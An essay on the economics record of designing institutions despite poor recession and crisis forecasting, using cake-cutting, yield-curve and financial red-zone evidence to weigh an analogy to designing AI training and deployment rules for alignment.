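# Designing institutions without forecasting: the record of economics and what it suggests for AI alignment

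## Forecasting and designing: two different tasks

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that starts with a desired outcome and works out rules that would produce it. Economists have used it, along with a good deal of experiment and practical knowledge, to help write the rules by which governments sell radio spectrum, hospitals take on new doctors and cities assign children to schools. Many of these rules have worked well, but economists have a poor record of forecasting recessions and financial crises. The philosophers of science Alexandrova and Northcott, in *Progress in Economics*, describe a similar contrast within microeconomics, whose models have a "famously spotty predictive record" but have helped economists build reliable institutions.

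The contrast may matter for AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers cannot predict in detail what a new model will do. If economists could build dependable institutions without forecasting, perhaps developers can build dependable ways of training and using AI models without forecasting either. Whether that inference holds depends on which predictions a design still needs.

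### Three kinds of claim about the future

An unconditional forecast is a statement of what will happen whatever anyone does, such as "there will be a recession next year". A conditional forecast is a statement of what will happen if someone takes a stated action or a stated condition holds, such as "if the central bank raises its interest rate to 5%, unemployment will rise". A design guarantee is a claim that, under given rules, the outcome will have a stated property across a range of circumstances. For example, a 40-tonne weight limit on a bridge amounts to a claim that the bridge will stand under any lorry up to that weight, and the engineer who sets the limit does not need to know which lorries will come.

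Economists already use the first two terms in much this way. Waggoner and Zha (1998), in *Conditional Forecasts in Dynamic Multivariate Models*, call a forecast unconditional when it places no restriction on the future values of the variables in a model, and conditional when it does. A conditional forecast might, for example, hold the federal funds rate (the interest rate that the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, steers) at 5% for the next year, or within some range. Several central banks routinely publish forecasts that assume a particular path for their own policy. *Evaluating Conditional Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, covers ways of testing such forecasts.

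Some conditional forecasts require more knowledge of causes than others. A forecaster may ask what unemployment will be if the interest rate turns out to be 5%, for whatever reason. Waggoner and Zha prove that, in the basic version of their model, past statistical patterns are enough to answer this question. A forecaster may instead ask what will happen if the central bank unexpectedly changes its policy, and that answer depends on the forecaster's assumptions about what causes what. People choosing an action or a set of rules are usually asking this second, causal kind of question.

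According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry, the philosopher Karl Popper held that science mostly yields predictions of the form "If X takes place, then Y will take place". To predict unconditionally that Y will take place, a forecaster must also establish that X will occur. Astronomers can do this for eclipses because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. Popper thought that modern society is none of these things, and that its future depends partly on discoveries that nobody can predict, because predicting a discovery would mean having already made it.

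To state the differences more precisely, let *y* be an outcome, *a* an action, *d* a set of rules, and *t* the participants' type, meaning the private knowledge or preferences that the designer does not know.

- An unconditional forecaster estimates P(*y*), the probability of each outcome *y*.
- A conditional forecaster estimates P(*y* | *a*), the probability of each outcome if someone takes action *a*.
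- A designer picks rules *d* so that *y*(*d*, *t*) ∈ *S* for every *t* in *T*. Here *y*(*d*, *t*) is the outcome that the rules produce with participants of type *t*, *S* is the set of acceptable outcomes, and *T* is the range of types with which the design has to cope.

Forecasting the outcome under rules *d* requires knowing how likely each type is, because P(*y* | *d*) is the sum of the probabilities of all the types *t* for which *y*(*d*, *t*) = *y*. The designer doesn't need those probabilities, because if the condition holds for every type in *T*, the outcome falls in *S* however likely each type is.

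### One child cuts, the other chooses

Eric Maskin, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for work on mechanism design, introduces the subject with a cake in *Introduction to mechanism design and implementation* (2019). A parent wants to divide the cake between Alice and Bob so that each child believes he or she has at least half. The parent could cut it down the middle if the children saw the cake as the parent does, but children rarely do, and the parent does not know how they see it. The solution is to have Bob cut the cake and Alice choose a piece. This method is thousands of years old, and Maskin finds it in the Old Testament story of Abraham and Lot, who had grazing land to divide.

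Suppose, for example, that the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, and each child values the whole at 1. Bob values the chocolate half at 3/4 and the vanilla half at 1/4. He can make one piece out of two-thirds of the chocolate, which is worth 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 to him. The other piece, with the remaining chocolate and all the vanilla, is worth 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Whichever piece Alice takes, Bob gets one he values at 1/2. Alice's values for the two pieces add up to 1, so at least one is worth 1/2 or more to her, and she can take that one.

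Which piece Alice takes depends on her tastes. If she values the chocolate half at 1/4 and the vanilla half at 3/4, the mostly vanilla piece is worth 5/6 to her, so she will want it. If she values the chocolate half at 9/10, the all-chocolate piece is worth 3/5 to her and the other only 2/5, so she will want the all-chocolate one. A parent who does not know Alice's tastes, and so cannot predict who will get which piece, can still say that neither child has to accept less than half.

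In the notation above, *d* is the rule that Bob cuts and Alice chooses, *t* is the pair of valuations, and *y* records what each child's piece is worth to that child. The acceptable set *S* contains every outcome in which both values are at least 1/2. The range *T* is very wide, but it is limited to valuations in which the values of the parts add up to the value of the whole cake, and it assumes that Bob can cut the cake wherever he likes.

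The guarantee concerns what each child can secure, which may differ from what each child gets. Maskin expects Bob to cut the cake into pieces he values equally, because Alice would otherwise take the bigger piece and leave him the smaller. But if Bob believes that Alice prefers vanilla, he might cut between the flavours and hope to keep the chocolate, which is worth 3/4 to him. If he is wrong, he will be left with the vanilla, which is worth 1/4 to him. The rules give Bob a safe option, but a parent who claims that he will use it is predicting something about Bob.

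A guarantee is therefore an unusual kind of prediction. It leaves open almost everything about the outcome except one property, but it covers every type in the range, not just the most likely. The economist Friedrich Hayek allowed for such coarse predictions in his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974). He called them "pattern predictions", which describe general attributes of a structure but contain no specific statements about its individual elements. He argued that economists can state the conditions under which a market will bring supply and demand into balance without being able to calculate the prices at which this will happen. He accepted that such theories have limited content, but he thought that evidence could still prove them false.

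A design guarantee can be false in two main ways. The designer may have the wrong *T*, so that circumstances arise outside the range. The rule for the cake, for example, would fail if a third child joined the table. Or the designer may have the wrong *y*(*d*, *t*), because participants do not behave under the rules as the theory supposes. Maskin (2007) acknowledges the second problem in his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*. He counts a mechanism as achieving a social goal when its predicted outcomes match the desired ones in every possible state of the world. Those predictions usually rest on Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no participant can gain by departing alone. In a footnote, Maskin describes it as "a prediction of how individuals in a mechanism will behave" and lists six other concepts that theorists have used for the same purpose.

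### Engineers and bridges

Scott Sumner, an American economist who writes mainly about monetary policy, has defended his profession's forecasting record since 2009 by comparing economists with civil engineers. In *Do We Want Civil Engineers to Predict Bridge Failures?*, a post on his blog The Money Illusion, he answers no, because people want engineers to prevent bridge failures. He quotes the economist James Hamilton's remark that if the Federal Reserve is doing its job properly, any recession should have been impossible to predict. Sumner adds that this strictly applies only to recessions that begin with a fall in demand, though he thinks supply disruptions are also hard to predict.

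Sumner explained the reasoning in a 2016 post for the economics website Econlib. Engineers may be able to say that a crumbling overpass will probably fall within 12 months if nobody repairs it. Other engineers then prop it up, and it stays standing. The conditional forecast was excellent, but an unconditional forecast of collapse would have been wrong. Sumner thinks economists are in the same position, because they help run monetary policy as well as predict its results. If the Federal Reserve prevents every recession it sees coming, the only ones that occur will be those it did not foresee.

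This explains how poor unconditional forecasts could coexist with good conditional ones. It does not show that economists have the good ones, since a profession that knew nothing about the causes of recessions would also fail to predict them. A better test is whether the institutions and policies economists design work, and Sumner himself has reservations about that. In an October 2023 post for Econlib, he wrote that recessions have become less frequent since 1982, but that economists' failure to devise better policies for preventing them is cause for dismay. He is still just as critical of forecasting. In *The odd disappearance of the business cycle*, Sumner (2026) lists three recent recession calls that failed and asks pundits to stop trying to predict recessions.

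Readers of the two Econlib posts raised an objection that matters beyond monetary policy. Richard Fulmer replied to the 2023 post that nobody can prevent a failure without first predicting how it might occur. Engineers look for cracks because they know that cracks come before collapse. A reader of the 2016 post complained that central banks' models had not even allowed for the kind of recession that followed, whereas engineers' models do allow for bridges falling. Fulmer seems right. Engineers can prevent a collapse without predicting its date, but they need to know the ways in which a bridge can fail. An engineer who had never heard of metal fatigue would set the range *T* too wide and guarantee the bridge in cases where it could fail.

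The engineers who prop up Sumner's overpass are acting on a conditional forecast about a single structure they have inspected. The parent in the cake example has inspected nothing and relies instead on a rule that works for a wide range of tastes. Market designers hope to find rules more like the parent's, although in practice they may need both kinds of knowledge.

Popper recommended a way of acting under ignorance that relies less on either. In "piecemeal social engineering", reformers pursue one specific goal at a time so that they can notice and correct any unintended harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he based this approach on the premise that nobody can know what the future will be like. The approach works only if harm becomes visible while people can still reverse it.

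### From markets to AI models

In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules that turns what participants report or do into an outcome. An auction, for example, turns bids into a winner and a price. A bidder's type is how much he or she privately thinks the item is worth.

Two sets of rules surround an AI model in a comparable way. The training setup consists of the data, rewards and instructions with which developers shape the model's behaviour. The deployment setup consists of the permissions, instructions and checks under which people then use the trained model. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, treat parts of both as mechanisms. In their framework the designer attaches a reward to each action that an AI agent might take. In training the rewards can vary by degree; in deployment they may shrink to a list of what the agent may and may not do.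 The agent's type covers its preferences, the actions of which it is capable and the information it has, all of which may be hidden from the designer. (They use "alignment" as a name for the preferences themselves, which is narrower than the usual meaning.)

Bergemann and colleagues defend the approach by comparing it with auctions. An auctioneer can raise revenue without a satisfactory theory of how the human brain produces choices. Similarly, they aim to shape the behaviour of AI systems through preferences, beliefs and incentives without first explaining the systems' internal mechanisms. They regard research on those mechanisms as complementary to their own. They also acknowledge that it is unclear where an AI system's preferences come from and what, if anything, they are.

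### The argument in steps

The inference from economics to AI alignment can now be set out in full:

1. Economics forecasts poorly.
2. Economics designs some institutions well.
3. It could do the second without being able to do the first.
4. Alignment resembles the second task in the ways that matter.
5. So alignment may succeed without detailed forecasts of model behaviour.

This is an argument from analogy, so it concludes only that alignment *may* succeed. Premise 1 depends on the record of recession and crisis forecasts, which comes next, and on why those forecasts fail. The reasons also matter for premise 3, since the same problems might cause designs to fail. The evidence for premise 2 comes from spectrum auctions and from the matching of doctors, pupils and kidney donors.

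Premise 3 is the most ambiguous of the four. It could mean that designers managed without unconditional forecasts, which the cake example shows is possible. It could also mean that they managed without any prediction of how people would behave under the rules, which the cake example gives us reason to doubt. Moreover, recessions belong to macroeconomics and auctions to microeconomics, so economists might be bad at forecasting the business cycle but rather good at forecasting bidders. In that case, a successful auction would depend heavily on prediction. The theory of incentive compatibility, which concerns rules under which participants do best by reporting truthfully or acting as the designer intends, bears directly on this premise, as does the dispute over why some designed markets worked and others failed.

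Premise 4 applies the argument to AI. It depends on how far developers can already predict what a model will do, or correct it when they cannot, and on whether mechanism design can usefully describe training and deployment. It also depends on how AI systems differ from bidders and job applicants, who do not usually get their preferences from the auctioneer or employer. The final section discusses how much of the conclusion still holds.

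## How well economists forecast recessions and crises

The main evidence for premise 1 comes from forecasts of economic growth, which banks, research firms and international organisations publish regularly. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) compared these forecasts with what happened in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They counted a recession whenever a country's output, after inflation, fell over the calendar year. This happened in 153 of the 1,306 country-years in their data, or about 12%.

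The private-sector forecasts come from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys forecasters and publishes their average forecast, the "consensus". The consensus forecast showed output falling in only 5 of the 153 cases in April of the year before the recession, and in 118 by October of the recession year. Forecasters also raised some false alarms, predicting a fall in output when it grew. The table gives the results at four dates, and those of an imaginary forecaster who never predicts a recession. The percentages are calculated from the counts in the paper.

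| Date of forecast | Hit rate (share of 153 recessions foreseen) | False-alarm rate (share of 1,153 other years) | Recession calls that came true | Share of all years called correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, year before | 5 (3%) | 8 (0.7%) | 5 of 13 (38%) | 88.1% |
| October, year before | 14 (9%) | 18 (1.6%) | 14 of 32 (44%) | 88.0% |
| April, same year | 84 (55%) | 27 (2.3%) | 84 of 111 (76%) | 92.6% |
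| October, same year | 118 (77%) | 33 (2.9%) | 118 of 151 (78%) | 94.8% |
| Never predicts a recession | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | none made | 88.3% |

Consensus forecasts made in April of the year before were right about whether output would fall in 1,150 of the 1,306 cases. An imaginary forecaster who knows nothing about any country and always predicts no recession would have been right in 1,153. Economists beat this baseline only with forecasts made during the year in question, and by October nine months of that year have already passed. The early forecasts contained some information. When the April consensus predicted a recession for the following year, one occurred 38% of the time, about three times the usual rate. But the consensus made only 13 such predictions in 23 years.

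Growth forecasts can look accurate on average and still miss every recession, because recessions are rare. Suppose a country's output grows by 3% in nine years out of ten and falls by 2% in the tenth. A forecaster who predicts 2.5% growth every year will be half a percentage point too low in each good year and 4.5 points too high in the bad one. The average error is zero and the forecast is close in most years, but it is badly wrong in the year when people most need a warning. In An and colleagues' data, April forecasts of the following year's growth were too high by an average of 5.9 percentage points when that year turned out to be a recession.

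A growth forecast is usually a central estimate, so a forecaster can publish a positive number while worrying about a recession. In the example above, a forecaster who sees a 40% chance of the bad outcome should expect growth of 0.6 × 3% − 0.4 × 2% = 1%. The expected figure turns negative only when the chance of a recession passes 60%. This may excuse some of the misses in October, by which time forecasters had often begun to lower their numbers. It doesn't excuse the misses in April, because forecasts early in the year before a recession were very close to the average for all years, so forecasters apparently saw no unusual danger.

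The IMF's own economists did no better. Their forecasts from April of the year before missed 147 of the 153 recessions, against 148 for the consensus, and raised 14 false alarms, against 8. Across all years, the errors in the two sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.9, so a reader learns little more from both than from one. An and colleagues also compared the accuracy of forecasts made in October of the year before. The consensus was more accurate in 47 of the 63 countries, but the difference was statistically significant in only 14 of them.

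Forecasters missed strong booms as well. The paper defines a boom as a year in which growth exceeded the country's average by more than one standard deviation, a measure of how much growth usually varies. It found 175 booms, and even in December of the boom year, forecasts were about 1.5 percentage points too low. Forecasters seem to have trouble with any large departure from normal, which optimism alone would not explain. They may lack information, have little incentive to stand out, or change their minds too slowly.

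The 153 recessions are not independent tests, because 40 of them fell in 2009. Anyone who had foreseen the global financial crisis would have scored far better. But forecasters did even worse before the crisis. The consensus forecasts made in April of the previous year missed all 70 recession years before 2008.

### The missing recession of 2023–24

False alarms were rare in those data, but economists later raised a prominent one. *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts* (Mouynes, 2026) reports that most big banks went into 2023 forecasting an American recession, which never came. Many economists had changed their minds by December 2023, when *Wide-ranging survey of 38 business economists* (Fortune, 2023), an Associated Press story, reported that more than three in four expected the country to avoid a recession.

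Much of the case for a recession rested on the yield curve, which shows the interest rates on government debt of different lengths. Lenders normally want a higher rate for tying up their money for ten years than for three months. The curve is inverted when the long-term rate falls below the short-term one. The long-term rate depends partly on the short-term rates that investors expect, and investors who expect a recession also expect the central bank to cut short-term rates. An inversion can therefore be a sign that investors expect a recession.

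The New York Fed's *Probability of US Recession Predicted by Treasury Spread* converts the term spread, the gap between ten-year and three-month rates, into a probability of recession twelve months later. This approach had an excellent record. In *The Term Spread As Recession Predictor, Post-2024* (2026), Menzie Chinn, an economist who writes the blog Econbrowser, fitted a simple version to American data from 1960 to 2018. A forecaster who called a recession whenever the estimated probability passed 33% would have caught every one since 1960, leaving aside the unusual pandemic recession of 2020. In August 2022, the Chicago Fed article *Monetary Policy, Inflation Outlook, and Recession Probabilities* described an inverted yield curve as "a powerful near-term predictor of recessions".

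The yield curve inverted deeply that year. In Econbrowser's *The Recession Call Revisited*, Chinn estimated the chance that the United States would be in recession in January 2025. A simple model gave 79% using data from 1986 to October 2023, and 50% without the data after 2018. No recession followed. When Chinn refitted the model with newer data in September 2026, it still gave a false alarm for 2024, and at the same 33% threshold it no longer caught the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09.

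In *Missing Recessions* (2026), Chinn and Laurent Ferrara investigated the false alarm for 2024. Chinn summarises the paper in Econbrowser's *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026). One possibility was that the term premium, the extra return investors want for holding long-term debt, had changed. If it shrinks, the yield curve can invert without anyone expecting a recession. Allowing for the premium made little difference. Adding the expected change in unemployment brought the estimated probability for 2024 below 40%, but the model then missed the recession of 2008–09. Adding the debt service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, helped most. It raised the model's pseudo-R², a measure of fit on which higher is better, from 0.26 to 0.57 and removed the false alarm.

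This explanation warrants caution because the United States has had only four recessions since the mid-1980s, and economists who try enough extra variables will eventually find one that fits so few cases. Two results support it, though neither guarantees that it will work next time. Chinn and Ferrara (2024), in *The Predictive Power of the Term Spread and Financial Variables*, had already found that the debt service ratio often improved the fit. The model with the ratio also predicts no recession in 2024 even when they fit it only to data from before 2020.

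The problem also occurred outside the United States. Econbrowser's *Does the Yield Curve Still Predict Recessions?*, a guest post covering several countries, reports that in 2022 the curve inverted in all of them except Japan, but recessions followed in only some.

To fight inflation, the Federal Reserve kept raising interest rates until July 2023 and did not cut them until September 2024, which made a recession more likely. A defence of the forecasters based on Sumner's argument about bridges, that they were right about the danger and the Federal Reserve averted it, therefore looks weak in this case.

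### What forecasters expect in late 2026

Forecasters now expect the American economy to keep growing. Pringle (2026), in *The seeds of the next recession are being sown*, reported a consensus forecast of 2.2% growth for 2027 and a Goldman Sachs forecast of 2.7%. The New York Fed's model gave a 12.4% chance of a recession by October 2027. Chinn (2026), in *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth*, reported that the economists the Philadelphia Fed surveys each quarter also expected continued growth and saw little risk of a fall in output.

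Michael Pearce of the consultancy Oxford Economics told clients in November that the causes of the next recession were already building up, including the debt that companies are taking on to pay for AI. He still expects growth in 2027 to be well above the consensus. Chinn's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), on Econbrowser, describes a survey of macroeconomists dated 30 November. Their most common answer for when the next recession would start was 2029 or later, and they thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause.

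In An and colleagues' data, which cover 63 countries, the October consensus was for growth the following year in 1,274 cases. Output fell in 139 of them, or 10.9%, compared with 11.7% of all cases. So knowing that forecasters expected growth hardly changed the odds of a recession. The odds for the United States alone may be different, but it would be unwise to rule out a recession in 2027 because the consensus does not include one.

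### Financial crises

Economists' most embarrassing forecasting failure was in 2008. In January, the consensus forecast was that American output would grow by about 3% in 2009, but it fell by 2.8%. When Queen Elizabeth II visited the London School of Economics in November 2008, she asked why nobody had noticed the crisis coming. The economist Tim Besley and the historian Peter Hennessy replied the following July, in a letter on behalf of the British Academy, that many people had foreseen a crisis but nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing and ferocity.

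Hank Paulson, the US Treasury secretary during the 2008 financial crisis, said that the cause, timing and severity of such crises were unpredictable. His successor, Tim Geithner, wrote that they "cannot be reliably anticipated or preempted". *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) quotes both men and argues that they were too pessimistic.

Greenwood and colleagues used data on 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, a period with 50 financial crises in their main sample. These were episodes in which panicking creditors pulled their money out of banks, or in which many banks failed and bank shares lost more than 30% of their value. The economists looked for periods in which debt and asset prices had both risen quickly over the previous three years. They put a country in the business "red zone" if two conditions held:

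- growth in business debt, relative to the size of the economy, was in the top fifth of all country-years; and
- growth in share prices was in the top third.

The household red zone works in the same way, with household debt and house prices.

A crisis began within three years in 34 of the 75 cases in the business red zone (45%) and in 42 of the 114 cases in the household red zone (37%). In normal times, when neither debt nor asset prices were growing unusually fast, a crisis followed about 7% of the time. Fast growth in debt alone was a much weaker sign. Even in the red zones, the chance of a crisis within one year was only 13% or 14%, so the timing remained hard to predict.

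The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007. After accounting for how many other countries were also in a red zone, Greenwood and colleagues estimate that the chance of an American crisis within three years rose from 31% in 2002 to 51% in 2006. An official watching these figures would have had good reason to worry, but would have had to keep worrying for five years. The warnings of 2002 and 2003 were false alarms if a crisis had to follow within three years.

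The economists chose their indicators after 2008, so hindsight might have made the results look stronger than they should. To check, they ended the analysis in 2000. The results for businesses hardly changed and those for households became stronger. They also ran a check in which they set each year's thresholds using only the data available by that year. In this check, being in the red zone raised the probability of a crisis by 34 percentage points for businesses, down from 38 in the main analysis, and by 24 points for households, down from 30. They point out, too, that economists were tracing crises to debt-fuelled booms long before 2008. Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger did so in the 1970s.

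The red zones still produce many errors. Of the 50 crises, 18 came without either warning in the previous three years, and of the 170 cases in at least one of the zones, 109 were not followed by a crisis within three years. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A looser definition, the "yellow zone", catches 41 of the 50 crises, but only 20% of its warnings were followed by a crisis. If both businesses and households have to be in the red zone, 15 of the 19 warnings were followed by a crisis, but they cover only 7 of the 44 crises for which the economists had household data.

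The delay before a crisis helps explain why year-ahead growth forecasts give so little warning. In the sample, output never fell by 2% or more in the year after a country was in the business red zone, but it did so within four years in 40% of cases. A forecaster who saw a business boom and predicted no slump the following year would have been right, even though the boom was a sign of danger in later years.

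### What premise 1 can claim

Premise 1 needs to be narrower than "economics forecasts poorly". Economists are poor at forecasting, more than a few months ahead, whether a recession will begin in a particular year and how deep it will be. At that range, the consensus forecast is no better than always predicting no recession, and it may not be much better than a simple statistical model. In *Reassessing the Predictive Power of the Yield Spread for Recessions*, Coe and Vahey (2025) tested a yield-curve model with data up to the end of 2023 and found that it performed relatively well at the longer horizons that the Philadelphia Fed's panel of experts considers.

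A forecasting record is hard to judge without a baseline of this kind. Mouynes graded 135 year-ahead outlooks from fifteen institutions and found that only 16% named the event that went on to move markets. That is a low share, but informed guesses might not have done better. Recession forecasts can also be improved in real time by adding measures of economic uncertainty to a set of financial variables, according to *Does Uncertainty Really Predict Recessions?* (Hathhorn, Jackson and Owyang, 2026).

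Economists do better at recognising when a financial crisis has become unusually likely. Their warnings can be a good basis for action, although they too look useless by the standard of the table above, because someone who predicted a crisis within three years every time a country entered a red zone would be wrong more often than right. Suppose a regulator could prevent a crisis by making banks rely more on shareholders' money, which absorbs losses, and that doing so would cost a tenth as much as the crisis. The measure would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a crisis was above 10%. The regulator should therefore leave the banks alone when the chance is the normal 7% and act when it is 40%, even though the action will probably turn out to have been unnecessary. Using a fuller model, Greenwood and colleagues similarly conclude that policymakers should ignore the warnings only if they think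 false alarms are extremely costly compared with missed crises.

Rapid growth in debt and house prices is therefore rather like a crack in one of Sumner's bridges. But the regulator still has to know how likely extra capital is to prevent a crisis. If it would prevent only one crisis in five, its benefits would exceed its costs only when the chance of a crisis was above 50%, and a 40% warning would no longer justify it. The red-zone figures show how often crises followed booms, but not how often a given policy would have prevented them.

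## Why economic forecasts fail

A regulator deciding whether to make banks hold more capital needs a conditional forecast, a prediction of what will happen if the banks have to do so. Whether economists can supply a good one depends on why they fail to predict recessions. If the reason is that central banks prevent the recessions economists foresee, economists' knowledge of causes may be sound. But if forecasts fail because people behave differently under each new policy, designing institutions is difficult for the same reason, since designers introduce new rules.

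### Forecasts that change the outcome

When policymakers act on forecasts, as Sumner's engineers do when they prop up an overpass, there may be no correct forecast to publish. Suppose a recession has a 60% chance if the central bank does nothing and a 20% chance if it cuts interest rates, and the bank cuts rates whenever the published forecast is above 50%. A forecast of 60% prompts a cut, which lowers the chance to 20%. If the forecaster anticipates the cut and publishes 20% instead, the bank doesn't cut and the chance stays at 60%. No other number is correct either, because the chance is always 20% or 60%. But the two conditional forecasts, 60% without a cut and 20% with one, are correct whatever the bank does.

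The problem is milder if the bank responds in proportion to the forecast. If it reduced the chance of a recession by 0.8 points for every point in the published forecast, the forecaster could publish an accurate forecast of 33.3%, because 60 − 0.8 × 33.3 is about 33.3. But the forecaster would have to predict the bank's response as well as the economy to find that number.

Optimistic growth forecasts may also help to cause recessions. *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism* (Beaudry and Willems, 2018) studies this using the IMF's forecasts. Any growth forecast looks too optimistic once a recession has arrived, so the paper measures forecasters' optimism about a country from their forecasts for other countries. This is possible because the IMF regularly moves its "mission chiefs", who head its country teams, from one country to another, and some chiefs are habitually more optimistic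 than others. If a chief had covered Albania, Rwanda and Thailand, the paper uses the forecasts for Albania and Thailand to estimate how optimistic that chief was likely to be about Rwanda. This isolates the effect of optimism as long as the IMF does not tend to send its optimists to countries with worse prospects.

They estimate that overestimating growth two and three years ahead by an average of one percentage point raises the chance of a recession in the third year by about 8 percentage points. Recessions, which they define as falls in output per person, occurred in about 25% of the years in their sample. Debt is the likely reason for the added risk. After a more optimistic forecast, growth was faster for two years, but governments and private borrowers took on more debt, and growth was slower from the fourth year onwards.

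The size of the effect is uncertain. The 8-point estimate uses two measures of optimism, the chiefs' own optimism and the error in each team's one-year forecast, and in one version of the analysis a standard statistical test casts doubt on whether they are valid. Using the chiefs' optimism alone gives a larger but less precise estimate of 14 to 17 points. Beaudry and Willems found no significant effect in advanced economies, where people can consult many other forecasts. Over-optimism of this kind therefore does little to explain the American recession of 2008.

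People reacting to what they are told is less of a problem for a designer, because participants are supposed to know the rules and respond to them. If the designer predicts a Nash equilibrium, publishing the prediction doesn't make it wrong, whereas publishing the recession forecast above did.

Good rules can also limit the harm that bad forecasts do. Beaudry and Willems mention Chile, which in the late 2000s based its budgets on a cautious estimate of the price of copper, an important export. This did not require Chile to foresee the global financial crisis, but according to the economist Jeffrey Frankel, it left the government able to support the economy when the crisis came.

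### Prices that already contain the forecast

If investors all knew that a share costing $100 today would cost $110 next week, they would buy it now, and the price would rise to almost $110 at once. Next week's price would then move only in response to news that investors had not expected. In symbols, and leaving aside the normal return that investors want for holding a share,

P(today) = E[P(next week) | everything investors know today],

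where E means the expected value. The expected change in the price is therefore zero. Economists call this the efficient market hypothesis. If it holds, even an economist who understands the market perfectly cannot say whether the share will go up or down.

The argument only works where people can profit from a predictable pattern. In Access Magazine, the economist Daniel McFadden notes that shrewd people do exploit others' inconsistencies in very active markets such as finance, but not everywhere. Investors can't buy national output today and sell it next year, so trading need not eliminate a foreseeable fall in output as it would a foreseeable fall in a share price. Market efficiency may therefore excuse economists for failing to predict a crash, but not for most of the recessions they missed.

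The designer of a stock exchange can write its rules without forecasting prices, but needs to know what those rules allow a clever trader to do, because traders who look for predictable prices will also look for loopholes.

### Late data, shocks and cautious forecasters

An and colleagues suggest more ordinary reasons why forecasters miss recessions. Statistics arrive late, political crises and other shocks are hard to foresee, and forecasters may lose more from a wrong recession call than they gain from a right one. Suppose a wrong call hurts a forecaster's reputation three times as much as a right call helps it. Predicting a recession then helps their reputation on average only if its chance is above 75%, so a forecaster who puts the chance at 60% will keep quiet.

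Forecasters may also be slow to change their minds. If they used all new information immediately, one revision would not predict the next. An and colleagues found that when the consensus forecast fell by one point between October and April, it tended to fall by a further 0.35 points by the following October. But in recession years the further fall was only about 0.09 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This slowness therefore does not seem to explain why forecasts were still too high during the recession year, although the test does not cover revisions made before the previous October. An and colleagues leave the cause open but lean somewhat towards a lack of information, because forecasters miss booms as well.

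These problems often matter less to a designer. Alice knows her own tastes in cake, so the parent does not have to wait for statistics about them. Shocks do harm only if they fall outside the range *T* that the design covers, such as a dog eating the cake before it is divided.

### Patterns and particulars

Hayek thought economists would always lack the information for precise forecasts. Prices depend on facts scattered among huge numbers of people and on how those people are connected, so averages can't replace the details. He noted that Spanish scholars had recognised this in the sixteenth century, when they wrote that only God could know the "mathematical price" of a good.

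Hayek's Nobel lecture compares the economist with a spectator at a ball game between players of roughly equal skill. Someone who knew the state of every player's attention, heart and muscles at each moment could probably predict the result, but nobody can know all that. A spectator who knows the rules can still soon tell which game it is and what kinds of move to expect. Hayek had made the same distinction in a 1964 essay, *The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, which *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* quotes at length. Some theories, he wrote, are destined to remain "algebraic" because nobody can put numbers in place of the variables. His best example was Darwin's theory of evolution, which describes a general pattern without the details.

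The main objection is that such predictions may be too vague to test. Scheall, in *Slaves of the defunct*, argues that Hayek was wrong to think anyone could test them, even in a limited sense. He also thinks Hayek's and Keynes's theories of the business cycle are too loosely specified to yield even a pattern prediction. One of his examples is the rule Abba Lerner, a follower of Keynes, proposed in 1943, that a government could avoid both inflation and unemployment by keeping total spending at the right level. If a government tries this and unemployment rises, Lerner's defenders can always reply that officials misjudged the level.

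It is also unclear what counts as a pattern. Giocoli (2016), in *Truth or precision?*, complains that the leading macroeconomic models missed the "pattern" of 49 out of 77 countries being in recession in 2009, which looks more like a list of particulars. Market designers would still like Giocoli's conclusion that economists should help devise institutions that prevent the worst outcomes, and should be much more modest about their forecasts.

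Scheall is more charitable to Hayek in *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, where he argues that a prediction is falsifiable if it rules something out, and that people in any science can rescue a theory by blaming another assumption. Hayek did say that his own theory of unemployment would be called into question if wages rose generally, with a constant money supply, and unemployment did not follow. The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg took a middle position in *Are generic predictions enough?* (1989). He accepted that economists make real "generic" predictions, but thought economics seemed unable to move beyond them.

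A design guarantee is easier to test if the designer states in advance the rules, the range of circumstances it covers and the promised result. A claim that an auction "will work well if bidders are sensible" is no easier to test than Lerner's rule, because its defenders can blame any failure on the bidders.

### The Lucas critique

The problems described so far mainly affect unconditional forecasts. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas described one that also affects conditional forecasts. Economists estimate statistical relations from behaviour under one policy, but people may change their expectations when the policy changes, and the relations then shift.

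Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, follows this equation:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Unexpected inflation reduces unemployment because firms hire more people when prices rise faster than the wages they have already agreed to pay. For years inflation has moved between 1% and 3%, and everyone has expected 2%. An economist who looks only at past inflation and unemployment will find that

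unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation,

and this will fit the data perfectly. It implies that the government can bring unemployment down from 5% to 3% by raising inflation to 6%.

At first the policy works, and unemployment falls to 5 − 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 3%. Then people come to expect 6% inflation, and unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays at 6%. To get unemployment back to 3%, the government would need inflation of 10%, then 14% once people expected 10%, and so on. If it returned to 2% inflation while people still expected 6%, unemployment would rise to 7%.

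Hayek had similarly warned in 1974 that unemployment was bound to reappear as soon as inflation stopped accelerating, but his reasoning was different. He thought inflation drew workers into jobs that could last only while it continued.

The economist's fitted equation failed, but the first equation, which includes expectations, remained true. Someone who knew that equation and how people form their expectations could have forecast the results of the policy correctly. Conditional forecasts are therefore still possible under the Lucas critique, but a good fit with past data is a poor reason to trust them when the policy is new.

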